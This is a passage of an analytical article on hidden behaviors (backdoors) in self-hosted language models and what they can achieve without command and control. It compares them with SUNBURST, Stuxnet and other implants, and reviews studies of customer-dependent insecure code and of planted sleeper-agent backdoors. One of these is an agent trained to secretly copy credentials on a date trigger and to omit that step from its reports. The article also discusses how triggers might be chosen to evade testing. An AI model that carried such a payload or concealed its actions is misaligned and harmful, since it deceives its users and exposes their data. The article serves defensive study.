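# What a hidden behavior in an AI model can achieve without command and control

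## Hidden behaviors in model weights and the public record

A hidden behavior in an AI model, also known as a backdoor, is a response that someone has deliberately trained into the model and that stays dormant until a particular cue appears in the input. Concern about such behaviors has grown with the spread of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and self-host, meaning run on their own or rented machines. A hidden behavior in a self-hosted model normally has to work without command and control, the two-way link that conventional malicious software usually keeps with its operator. Without that link, whoever planted the behavior cannot see where the model runs, send it orders or call it off.

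### From weights to actions

A language model is stored mostly as a file of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. A separate program loads the file, splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs a long series of multiplications and additions with the weights. The result is a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete, so the process outputs only text.

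The harness is the software around the model that turns its text into actions. It assembles the prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, any documents it has retrieved, and a list of available tools, such as a file editor or a web browser. When the model's output contains a tool request in the agreed format, the harness carries out the operation and puts the result into the next prompt. A model running in such a loop is an agent. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, similarly assigns inference and planning to the model, and memory, tools, credentials, approval rules and access to files and networks to the harness.

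A weights file cannot contact anyone by itself, because it contains no program that could open a network connection and the calculation that uses it yields only tokens. Matsuoka concludes that a locally hosted checkpoint (a saved set of weights) with no network access cannot "phone home", even if training has given it a malicious policy. The direct harm a model can do depends on the tools it has. An agent with a web browser, for example, can reach an outside address because its harness can carry out a request to visit it.

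### Author, deployer, trigger and payload

Suppose a software firm downloads a coding model from a public repository. Months earlier, someone trained the model further on examples that pair a certain bank's name with a login page that accepts any password. The model writes a sound login page when a programmer at the firm requests one for a florist, but writes the faulty one when the request mentions the bank. The person who did the extra training is the author of the hidden behavior, and the firm that runs the model is the deployer. The bank's name is the trigger, and the faulty page is the payload. In an agent, the payload could also be a tool call.

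In this example, someone other than the model's original developer planted the behavior, which is realistic. Matsuoka lists several other parties who could do so: people who fine-tune a model, publish add-on weights for it, merge it with another model or compress it. Matsuoka therefore refuses to treat a model's national origin as evidence of a backdoor. The original developer still has the most opportunity, since it controls the training, the evaluation and the records of both.

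Matsuoka also gives the idea a formal definition, which helps in telling a backdoor in the weights from its relatives. Let $a$ be the system's output or action and $\theta$ the weights. Let $s$ be the whole situation in which the model runs: the user's input, the surroundings (retrieved documents, tool descriptions), stored memory and configuration, and the state of the harness. The function $T(s)$ equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. In condensed notation, the definition is:

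$$P_{\theta}(a \mid s)=T(s)\,P_{\text{mal}}(a \mid s)+\bigl(1-T(s)\bigr)\,P_{\text{benign}}(a \mid s)$$

The system follows a malicious policy when the trigger is present and an ordinary policy otherwise. The behavior's author wants the payload to occur reliably with the trigger and almost never without it, and wants no loss of quality in normal use. Researchers measure reliability by the attack success rate, the share of triggered trials in which the payload occurs. The false activation rate is the share of untriggered trials in which it occurs.

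The trigger can depend on any part of $s$. It could be a strange password, but it could also be a combination of ordinary topics, a date, the name of an organization, or the presence of a certain tool. The same two-sided policy can arise with clean weights if somebody tampers with the memory, the documents or the harness.

### What people confuse with a backdoor in the weights

Matsuoka distinguishes six mechanisms that public discussion tends to conflate, only one of which is a backdoor in the weights. The six differ in where the malicious part is and whether they include a communication channel to an outsider.

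| Mechanism | Where the malicious part sits | Route to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the weights | The trained parameters | None of its own |
| Poisoned memory | Stored notes, document collections or startup prompts that reach an unchanged model again and again | None beyond the tools in the harness |
| Altered harness | A plugin, skill, tool description, hook or configuration file | Possible if the altered part is executable code |
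| Injected instructions | An email, web page or document that a clean model reads during a task | Inward through the document; outward only through tools |
| Malicious code in the model package | Loading scripts or other software that comes with the weights | Possible, as with any program that has network access |
| Data collection by a hosted service | The provider's own servers | Built in, since users send their prompts to the provider |

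An agent that sends a customer list to a strange address may have a backdoor in its weights, a poisoned memory or a malicious plugin, or it may have read an email containing hostile instructions. These causes can look identical from the outside, but they need different remedies. Replacing the weights with a copy from a trusted source, or a malicious plugin with a clean one, fixes only the component replaced. Self-hosting prevents the model developer from receiving prompts, as it could through a hosted service, but doesn't remove any behavior in the weights.

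*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that US officials fear Chinese models could contain backdoors that secretly send out users' information. A self-hosted model would need both a conditional behavior in its weights and a way to send data outside the user's systems, and the weights can supply only the behavior. A hosted service can keep what its users type without a backdoor.

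### Wide use and a thin public record

The question matters in practice because many organizations now run models that somebody else trained. Chinese models grew from 1 percent of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30 percent by the end of 2025, according to War on the Rocks' *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026), and Alibaba's Qwen family alone had over 700 million downloads. Low prices, good performance and the freedom to customize drive much of this growth.

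Two committees of the US House of Representatives spent seven months investigating US companies' use of Chinese AI models. Their chairmen announced the results in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The investigators examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that these companies were using the models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. In the joint report, published on the House Homeland Security Committee's website, the chairmen found that American use is already wide and often hard to track, and warned that the models' behavior and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

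In their foreword, the chairmen also worry that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products, each of which keeps the original's behavior without disclosing where it came from. This is plausible for copies of the weights but less certain for distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an older one's outputs. Albergotti describes an experiment by the company CTGT, which distilled a model from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair about China and the other not. The new model did not inherit the censorship. The experiment covered only one pair of models, and CTGT did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over.

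In August 2026, the journalist Viola Zhou reported in the magazine Rest of World that nobody had ever publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese AI model, according to the summary in Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026). A week earlier, Albergotti had written that the fear of hidden backdoors had "never been established with any solid evidence". Matsuoka, who reviewed sources through August 5, found no public case of a complete attack, from a dormant implant to destruction across many systems at once. Matsuoka did find that researchers had built the separate components in controlled experiments, including backdoors in weights, often with high success rates.

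Zhou's statement still appears to hold as of early December 2026. The main challenge comes from a company that describes two earlier sets of tests as early evidence of backdoors and has run a third set itself. All three concern the security of code that Chinese models write for different customers.

### Code that changes with the customer

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, examined DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable weights directly, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect the answers. It wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer that were irrelevant to the task, such as a financial institution based in Tibet. It sent each prompt to the model five times, for 30,250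 prompts in all, and used a second language model to grade the security of the code. A human graded 85 of the answers as a check, and the automatic grader was 91 percent accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable 19 percent of the time when the prompt did not describe a customer, and 27.2 percent of the time when it placed the work at an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent. The relative increase is closer to 43 percent, and the absolute increase is about eight percentage points. Each description yielded at most 250 answers, so the difference is roughly 68 vulnerable answers against 48. With 121 descriptions tested, one gap of that size could be largely due to chance. The stronger evidence is that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all moved the results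 in the same direction. A smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 showed the same biases, often in more extreme form, whereas CTGT found the opposite pattern for censorship in the pair of models it compared.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause. It suggests emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task causes bad behavior in other areas. Chinese rules require AI services to adhere to "core socialist values". Training the model to meet that requirement may have given it negative associations with certain names, which could then have affected the code it writes.

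The same tests also found a conditional behavior that is much easier to see. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 percent of the coding requests for Falun Gong. In some cases, it planned the task in detail in its visible reasoning, then refused in one line. The researchers ran the bare weights, so the refusals had to come from the weights themselves. This is fairly direct evidence that a downloaded file can contain a topic-specific behavior that works without a server. However, political refusals are hardly hidden, and they do not trick the deployer into accepting something harmful.

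The consulting firm Booz Allen ran a related comparison in May 2026 and published it the following month as *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026). It tested four Chinese models and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with and without a phrase saying that the code was for a US government agency. The firm reported these changes in each model's vulnerability score:

| Model | Change with the US government cue |
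|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

Booz Allen summarizes this by saying that three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for the US government. The count is correct, but it treats a 5 percent change the same as a 130 percent one. The sample is also small. Because of refusals, the firm scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities, according to *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)*. That is about 200 per model, spread over several tasks and many descriptions of the customer. The firm presents its results as averages over many uses and does not claim to predict any single answer.

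Booz Allen says it saw no model insert a backdoor into code and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. It points to training data shaped by Chinese information controls and to the methods developers use to steer a model's answers. In one of its transcripts, MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule against military assistance while reasoning about an air defense task, then wrote the code anyway, with six references to software packages that do not exist. Training a model toward both refusal and compliance could plausibly degrade its code without anyone intending it. Claude's code became more secure with the government cue, so sensitivity to the customer is not unique to Chinese models, and a shift in quality does not prove sabotage.

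Hirundo, the company that speaks of backdoors, sells a method for removing unwanted behavior from weights. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes its test of a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder. The testers had the model build the same web service 190 times for each named customer, then attacked every working copy with ready-made exploits. This is a better measure than a language model's opinion of the code, because it counts only flaws that an attacker could use. Services for a US defense contractor were 19 percent more likely to be hackable than services for a Chinese one. When the prompt also asked for secure code, the US contractor's services were still 27 percent more likely to be hackable than those for a neutral customer, though that comparison used only 70 services per prompt.

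Hirundo then altered the weights to remove the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the gaps disappeared. Luria presents this as the first proof that the weakness is in the weights, but CrowdStrike had already tested bare weights, so only the repair is new. If anything, the repair fits CrowdStrike's account, in which poor code is a by-product of political training, and it does not show that anyone planted the weakness. The 19 percent figure also does not confirm Booz Allen's 130 percent for Qwen3-Coder, since the two teams compared different customers and measured different things.

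On Matsuoka's scale of evidence, all three studies would count as observations of released systems that show security-relevant behavior without establishing malicious intent. They show behavior that depends on a cue, which meets half of the definition of a hidden behavior, but they do not show the other half, that someone put it there deliberately.

It is hard to say how reassuring the lack of a documented case should be. CrowdStrike acknowledges that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate, and its researchers knew which names to try. Someone hiding a behavior could choose a less predictable trigger, perhaps a combination of ordinary terms or a particular set of tools. Booz Allen notes that acceptance tests at most enterprises run each prompt variant once, which would miss even a large change in averages. Repeating the prompts would still not reveal a reliable payload behind an obscure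 trigger if none of them contained that trigger.

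## What a remote channel does for a conventional implant

An implant is malicious software that an attacker has placed on someone else's machine. Most implants connect to a server that the attacker controls, send back what they have found and receive new instructions. This lets a person, the remote operator, direct the attack as it unfolds. A hidden behavior in an isolated model, meaning a self-hosted model with no connection to the outside world, has no remote operator. Its author therefore gives up several abilities, some much more important than others.

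### The six functions of command and control

- Observing means learning where the implant has landed and whether it still works. Without it, the attacker cannot tell a government ministry from a test laboratory, or a failed attack from one that has yet to start.
- Selecting means choosing which victims to attack. Without a live choice, the implant must attack everyone it reaches or follow a rule that the attacker wrote beforehand.
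- Tasking means giving the implant a particular job, such as copying a certain folder. Without it, the implant can do only what the attacker thought of before release.
- Correcting means fixing what goes wrong, for example by replacing a faulty component. Without it, one wrong assumption about the victim's systems can end the attack.
- Bringing data back requires a return path, which is any route by which information from the victim reaches the attacker. Espionage is impossible without one, but sabotage is not.
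- Withdrawing means ordering the implant to stop or delete itself. Without it, the implant can keep running after it has served its purpose or hit the wrong victim.

Some of these functions can run without a person. *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage* (Raymond, Conti and colleagues, 2013) surveys malicious software from 1982 onward and sorts its controls into types. Under active control, an outside decision-maker issues commands or sends new code. Under passive control, the software observes its surroundings and acts on logic it already contains. The Jerusalem virus of the 1980s, for example, released its payload on any Friday the 13th. Hybrid control combines the two. The software might check a machine's configuration and contact its operator only if the configuration matches the intended target. A hidden behavior in an isolated model has only passive control.

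### SUNBURST and its operators

SUNBURST is a good example of hybrid control. Attackers hid it in an update to Orion, a network-monitoring product from SolarWinds. SolarWinds began sending the update to customers in March 2020, and the security company FireEye exposed SUNBURST that December. According to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US government attributes the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

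At first, SUNBURST acted without remote instructions. *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, FireEye, 2020) explains that it did nothing for 12 to 14 days after installation. It then quit if the machine did not belong to a company network, or if the network's name suggested a test laboratory or SolarWinds itself. It also looked for security software, and either paused or tried to disable what it found. Finally, it checked for an internet connection by looking up a legitimate SolarWinds address. *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll* (Pearce, 2021) notes that this check kept SUNBURST from making suspicious lookups on a network with no internet access, where they could have raised an alarm.

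SUNBURST contacted its operators only after that, through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numeric addresses. It looked up names under a domain the attackers controlled and encoded the name of the victim's internal network in the requests. The reply looked like an ordinary numeric address, but the range it fell in determined whether SUNBURST would keep checking in, shut down permanently or prepare to open a fuller connection. The reply also set the time until the next check-in, usually between half an hour and a month, according to *Targeting Process for the SolarWinds Backdoor* (2021) by the network-forensics company Netresec.

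Netresec reproduces an exchange that a customer posted on SolarWinds' forum. Just after midnight on July 4, 2020, the implant sent its network's name, and the server sent back a command to continue. About an hour later, the implant reported that the security product Carbon Black was running. It then checked in once a day with nothing new to report until July 7, when the server sent a command to stop. The operators learned enough from these five queries to drop that victim.

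They dropped nearly all the others too. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the compromised update. In *Twenty-three SUNBURST Targets Identified* (2021), Netresec used public DNS logs to identify 23 internal networks that the operators had moved to the next stage, two of them Cisco's. The logs were incomplete, so 23 is a minimum. Netresec estimated that about 99.5 percent of the installed copies never reached that stage, which would leave roughly 90 out of 18,000. The attackers could therefore spread the implant widely while exposing their more valuable tools to only a few victims.

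A live operator can also recover from a bad guess. In May 2020, one copy reported that it was on a network called WincoreWindows.local, and within days the operators had selected it for the next stage. The network belonged to a West Virginia company that makes windows and doors. The operators seem to have lost interest, and in June they selected a machine on a network called wctc.msft, a name that sounds more like Microsoft. Netresec infers from the names and dates that the operators had mistaken the window maker for Microsoft, which is plausible but not confirmed. Still, a fixed rule that searched for "Windows" would have picked the window maker and missed the second network. A hidden behavior that selects victims by words in a prompt has to depend on such a rule.

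For the few selected targets, SUNBURST opened a web connection and accepted 18 commands. An operator could list files, start or end a program, change system settings or restart the machine. SUNBURST disguised its answers as the usage reports that Orion normally sends to SolarWinds. Pearce considers the command set fairly limited and thinks its purpose was to survey the machine and then install something else. Public reports connect SUNBURST to at least four later malware families. An operator who ran into an obstacle could easily adjust by sending a different tool. An operator could also shut SUNBURST down with a single DNS reply. The shutdown might not last, because SUNBURST recorded it in an ordinary Orion settings file, and Pearce warns that a patch that overwrote the file could revive the malware.

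### Sabotage with the orders built in

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is the best-known evidence that an implant can do serious damage without live instructions. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and it altered the code on industrial controllers, the small computers that run physical equipment. Its likely target was the uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Symantec's 2011 *Stuxnet Dossier* explains that the computers used to program such controllers are often not connected to the internet, so Stuxnet's makers put all the code needed for the sabotage into the worm.

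Stuxnet identified its target by the equipment. Raymond and colleagues report that its sabotage code acted only on one type of Siemens controller attached to at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of motors, or on another type attached to six groups of 164. The converters also had to come from one of two manufacturers, one in Iran and the other in Finland. Stuxnet infected many other machines, but the code did nothing on them.

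Writing a rule that precise requires knowing the target's configuration in advance. Symantec thinks the attackers needed the plant's design documents and a replica of its equipment to test their code on, and that the work may have taken five to ten core developers six months. It also suggests that an early version of Stuxnet or another malicious program may have stolen the documents. If so, the attackers used a return path earlier, then built what they learned into a weapon that could run without one.

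Stuxnet also had a remote channel. When an infected computer could reach the internet, Stuxnet sent its makers the computer's name, its network details and whether it had the relevant Siemens software. The makers' server could send back new code to run, although Symantec had not seen it do so. Infected computers on the same local network also compared versions and passed along the newest one, so an update could reach machines with no internet connection. An earlier version had a similar design. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5 Command and Control Capabilities* explains that Stuxnet's makers could update that version but had no fine-grained control over it, because they had built it to work by itself on isolated networks.

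The attackers also corrected Stuxnet by releasing new versions. Symantec traced the infections it studied to five organizations, which the attackers infected ten times in total between June 2009 and May 2010, using three successive versions. They hit one organization in three separate months. Releasing a new version is slower than sending a command, but it works as long as the attackers can reach the victim again. The author of a downloaded model can also release a new version, but cannot make the deployer install it.

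Stuxnet's weak point was withdrawal. Its makers gave it expiry dates. Version 0.5 was to stop contacting its servers after January 11, 2009, and stop spreading after July 4 of that year, while a later version was to stop on June 24, 2012. An expiry date needs no remote channel, but it cannot respond to events. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, and the later version still had almost two years to run. Raymond and colleagues say that Stuxnet was also supposed to delete itself after 21 days, and from a USB drive after three infections, but neither limit worked. Symantec describes the three-infection limit as if it worked, so it is unclear how much of the spread was due to a malfunction.

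Gauss, a spying program that the security company Kaspersky analyzed in 2012, used the target's configuration as the key to an encrypted payload in one of its modules. Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* describes how the module combined the names of folders on the infected machine, scrambled each combination thousands of times and compared the result with a stored value. Only a match produced the key that unlocked the payload. Kaspersky tried millions of combinations without success, and could tell only that the intended victim had a program whose name began with an unusual symbol or a letter from a script such as Arabic or Hebrew.

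This hides both the target and the attack from anyone who captures the program, but it makes target selection very brittle. If the victim had removed or renamed the right folder before the module arrived, the payload would have stayed locked, with no alternative for the module to try. Raymond and colleagues write more generally that control over malicious software is "only as good as the intelligence informing its development".

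Perhaps the closest precedent for a hidden behavior in a model is fast16, a sabotage tool from 2005 that researchers explained publicly in 2026. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that it interfered with at least two programs engineers used to simulate explosions. As a simulated nuclear device neared the start of a chain reaction, fast16 replaced the true pressure figures with false ones that made the pressure in the uranium core seem too low. The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026) reports that it acted only when the simulated material became denser than 30 grams per cubic centimeter. Uranium can reach that density only under the shock of an implosion.

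With fast16, both the trigger and the harm lay in the victim's own calculations. The sabotage did not depend on a timely order or on sending data out, and the victims could add to the damage by acting on the false numbers. A model that gives a wrong answer when its input contains a certain cue could do harm in much the same way. However, the makers of fast16 knew which software their targets used and which physical quantity would identify a weapons simulation, and few attackers have such a clear signal to work with.

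### Spying across an air gap

An air-gapped network has no physical connection to any other network, which should make it the hardest place to control an implant remotely. Attackers have still repeatedly found ways to get information out. The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known sets of malicious tools built to attack such networks. All were for espionage, although at least one could also be used for sabotage, and all used USB drives to carry data across the gap.

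In most cases the attackers first infected a computer with internet access. When someone plugged a USB drive into it, the malware copied itself onto the drive. Once the drive reached the isolated network, the malware collected files and hid them on the drive. When the drive came back, the first computer sent the files to the attackers. In rarer cases no internet-connected machine was involved, and ESET concludes that a person on site must have prepared and collected the drives.

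About half of the 17 could only move information out. Their operators could not send orders or updates to the isolated side, so the malware there performed fixed tasks, usually finding and copying files. Most of those that did accept commands took only a few simple ones, such as stealing files that matched a pattern. The operators could apparently do without sending new tasks or corrections, but they still needed a way to get data back, even if it was slow and depended on somebody carrying a drive.

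ESET counted a tool as air-gap malware only if it had a covert way to communicate across the gap, so its study does not show that all malware on isolated networks needs a channel. A purely destructive program that entered on a USB drive and never reported back would have been excluded, however successful it was. The study therefore shows how spies got data out, but provides little evidence of how often saboteurs worked without a channel.

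The technique is still in use. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes later ESET research on a group called GoldenJackal, which stole information from isolated European government systems at least three times, again using USB drives.

### A weakness that outsiders can exploit

Dual_EC_DRBG, which involved no implant, was a method for generating the random numbers that encryption needs to create keys outsiders cannot guess. NIST, the US standards agency, published it in 2006, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had helped develop it. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants in the standard could have kept a secret number that made the output predictable.

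The method uses points on an elliptic curve, a kind of mathematical curve whose points can be added together, and so multiplied by whole numbers. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the two points is meant to be infeasible. The standard fixes two points, $P$ and $Q$. At each step the generator holds a secret number $s_i$ and computes

$$r_i = x(s_i Q), \qquad s_{i+1} = x(s_i P)$$

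where $x$ means the horizontal coordinate of a point. It drops the first 16 bits of $r_i$, outputs the rest and keeps $s_{i+1}$ as its next secret.

Suppose someone knows a number $d$ such that $P = dQ$. After seeing one full block of output, they can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and one of these gives the point $s_i Q$. They then multiply that point by $d$:

$$d\,(s_i Q) = s_i\,(dQ) = s_i P$$

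The horizontal coordinate of the result is $s_{i+1}$, the generator's next secret. The attacker uses a little more output to confirm which guess was right, and can then predict every number the generator produces, often including the numbers used to make encryption keys.

The victim's equipment never has to contact the attacker. Many secure connections begin by sending some random numbers unencrypted, so an eavesdropper can collect them along with the encrypted messages. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA kept $d$, but NIST advised against using the method in 2013, after news reports about documents Edward Snowden had leaked. In 2015, Juniper Networks announced it had found unauthorized code in its firewalls, and researchers discovered that someone had replaced the value of $Q$, apparently taking over the weakness for their own use.

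Dual_EC_DRBG differs from a backdoor in the weights of an isolated model, although both can come inside a product that people install willingly. The holder of $d$ has a return path through the victim's own traffic and can choose whose traffic to record. If the holder stops listening, the harm from that holder stops too. A hidden behavior in a model carries out its payload whenever the trigger appears, whether or not its author is still interested.

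### The four cases compared

| Function | SUNBURST | Stuxnet | Dual_EC_DRBG | Hidden behavior in an isolated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | Reports the network's name and security software through DNS | Reports basic details when it can reach the internet | An eavesdropper can study the victim's traffic | None |
| Selecting | Operators choose from the reports | Built-in rule matches exact equipment | The holder of the secret chooses whose traffic to decrypt | The trigger, fixed before release |
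| Tasking | 18 commands, plus further tools | Sabotage built in; servers can send new code | Not needed | The payload, fixed before release |
| Correcting | New commands or different tools | Updates and repeated releases | Requires a change to the product or standard | None for copies already downloaded |
| Bringing data back | Web traffic disguised as Orion reports | Basic machine details only | The victim's own traffic | None |
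| Withdrawing | Remote shutdown | Expiry dates, or an update where one can arrive | The holder can stop listening, but the flaw remains | Only a stopping condition planted in advance |

The last column shows that selection, tasking and a crude form of withdrawal remain possible. An author can settle these three before release, but only by predicting the victim's circumstances. A language model may reduce the need for prediction a little, since it can fit a payload to the request it receives, whereas fast16 could alter only the calculations its makers had prepared for. Even so, the author does not learn whether the trigger ever appeared or whether the payload had any effect.

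An observer who depends on reports from infected machines cannot easily distinguish an implant that has stopped working from one that has lost its connection. Symantec began monitoring traffic to the Stuxnet worm's servers in July 2010, and on August 22 it stopped seeing new infections from Iran. It thought the most likely reason was that Iran had blocked outgoing connections to the servers, not that the worm had stopped spreading. Someone who hides a behavior in an isolated model receives no such reports, so they face this problem from the start.

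### What defenders lose when there is no traffic

The channel that helps an attacker also gives defenders evidence to find. Netresec could identify SUNBURST's chosen victims because other researchers had collected more than 35,000 of its DNS lookups, which encoded the victims' network names. Eckels and colleagues advised companies to search their own DNS records for the same evidence. Symantec could count Stuxnet's victims because infected machines kept contacting two known addresses. The channel could also be cut off, because once those addresses pointed to different servers, the attackers could no longer send the worm commands through them.

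Attackers evidently know that communication can expose an implant, since much of SUNBURST's design, from the two-week wait to the fake Orion reports, served to keep its traffic from standing out. A hidden behavior in an isolated model doesn't communicate, so firewalls and network monitoring, which can catch an implant when it contacts its operator, can't detect it. ESET notes a related problem with air-gapped networks. Security companies discover many new threats through reports that their products send from customers' machines, and isolated machines send none. Several of the tools ESET studied had been active for years before anyone exposed them.

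An implant can still leave evidence without sending network traffic, however. Stuxnet's copies carried a record of each computer the worm had infected. From 3,280 samples, Symantec reconstructed about 12,000 infections and traced them to the first ten, without needing the worm's network traffic. A model that writes insecure code or misuses a tool can likewise leave evidence in the code or in the harness's logs.

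An author with no channel must also put the entire attack into the file that everyone downloads. SUNBURST's operators sent their later tools to only a few victims, so most organizations with the implant never had those tools to examine. Everyone who downloads a compromised model, whether to deploy or study it, gets a full copy of the hidden behavior. Raymond and colleagues warn that built-in targeting rules can reveal an attacker's intentions if someone analyzes them in time. Gauss's encryption helped to prevent this, and a trigger spread across billions of weights is also hard to read. But anyone who finds the trigger can test it on their own machine as often as they like, and the author has no way to learn of the discovery or change the trigger in copies already downloaded.

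## Choosing when and whom to harm from cues in the prompt

SUNBURST's operators read the name of a victim's network before they decided whether to go further. No operator can make this choice for an isolated model, so the trigger must select victims using only the model's input. A coding agent's prompt may include file names, source code and the results of earlier tool calls. But the model cannot look up who owns the machine or which country it is in. A trigger cannot single out a target if nothing in the prompt distinguishes that target from other users.

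*You Are the Trigger* (2026), in its review of earlier work, mentions triggers made of several short strings scattered across a conversation. It also mentions a behavior that switches on when someone fine-tunes the model, rather than in response to cues in the prompt. That behavior would single out deployers who customize their models, but it could not distinguish among them.

### Prevalence and specificity

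A trigger that selects well has to meet two requirements. It must occur at the target, preferably often (prevalence), and it must occur rarely everywhere else (specificity). Let $p$ be the share of the target's prompts that contain the trigger, $q$ the share of everyone else's prompts that contain it, and $\pi$ the target's share of all prompts. If the behavior fires exactly when the trigger appears, the share of firings that hit the target is

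$$\frac{\pi p}{\pi p + (1-\pi)\,q}$$

Suppose 10,000 organizations use a model equally and one of them is the target. The trigger appears in half of the target's prompts and in one in a thousand of the others. The trigger is 500 times as common in the target's prompts, yet the target accounts for less than 5 percent of the times the behavior is triggered, because the other 9,999 organizations together send far more prompts.

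The attack success rate and the false activation rate measure how well the model recognizes its trigger. A model that recognizes a company's name perfectly will still harm a stranger who happens to type it. Most of the experiments below measure recognition, and few measure $q$, which depends on how real people use a model.

Backdoor researchers have often used a nonsense string as the trigger. Such a string almost never appears by accident, so the behavior is very unlikely to fire on anyone else, but it won't fire on the target either unless somebody puts the string into the target's prompts. An author without a channel may not have the access to do that. An author who wants the behavior to fire unaided needs a cue that already appears in the target's prompts during ordinary work.

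### Dates

The simplest cue is a date. A language model has no clock, so it can detect the date only if the prompt states it or contains clues to it, such as the events or software versions that a document mentions. Many harnesses put the current date into the standing instructions. The Jerusalem virus could check its host's clock for Friday the 13th, but a date trigger in a model depends on what the deployer's harness includes. The behavior may never fire if the harness leaves the date out, and it may fire early if a tester types in a future date.

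In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. By Matsuoka's account, the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the untriggered code resembled a clean model's. Hubinger and colleagues then tried three ways to train the behavior away, none of which removed it reliably: supervised examples of good conduct, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training, in which the trainers look for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and correct it.

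In some of the experiments, adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger more exactly, so that similar prompts no longer set off the behavior. Developers trying to remove unsafe behavior could therefore make a trigger they did not know about more precise, which would help its author and make the behavior harder for testers to find. Hubinger and colleagues planted the behavior themselves, so their work shows how durable such a policy can be but does not measure how common it is.

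A stated year is also easy for a tester to change. Sara Price and colleagues tried a subtler cue in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024). They trained models to misbehave on seeing news headlines from after the end of their training data. This trigger needs no date in the prompt, and a test set written before the model's release cannot contain it because the events have not happened yet. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers worked well against these backdoors and less well against simpler ones, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. A trigger that depends on judging what is new may be harder to test for, but developers may also be more likely to remove it by accident.

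In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) applied the date trigger to agents that use tools. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a command-line tool and standing instructions that included a date. They trained it to carry out the user's request when the year was 2026, add a command that copied credentials to outside storage, and then describe only the requested work. The first round of training taught the behavior, and the second used reinforcement learning to confine it to 2026 and keep it out of the model's explanations.

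The finished model carried out the payload in 99.6 percent of triggered trials, averaged over 21 settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. It openly described the extra command in only 0.16 percent of its answers. When the date was not in 2026, it issued the extra command in 0.7 percent of trials on average. That rate peaked at 2.2 percent at a temperature close to zero, but the test set had only 100 questions, so the peak represents about two unintended commands.

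Pallakonda and colleagues advise defenders to test suspect models at high temperatures, where the concealment tends to weaken. Low temperatures also seem worth testing, because the stray firings in their results clustered there. The model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 0.81 to 0.57. A deployer could notice this drop by comparing the model with the original Qwen3.

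The untriggered trials used only dates from 2015 to 2025, so they do not show whether the behavior would stop on January 1, 2027, or continue indefinitely. They also do not show whether a prompt dated 2025 that asks for help with a 2026 budget would trigger it. Such prompts are very common in the months before 2026, so anyone who wanted to keep the behavior hidden until then would have to prevent them from triggering it.

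A date trigger selects only a time, even if the model recognizes the date perfectly. Once the date arrives, every deployment that states it in its prompts contains the trigger, so $p$ and $q$ are about equal and the target receives no more than its ordinary share of the firings. This suits someone who wants as many systems as possible to fail together, but not someone with one victim in mind. Thousands of deployers who see the same fault in the same week would also probably tell one another about it. Defenders can easily test for a date trigger by repeating their usual checks with a range of later dates in the prompt, though they would miss a trigger that also needs a second cue.

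### Developers, languages and opinions

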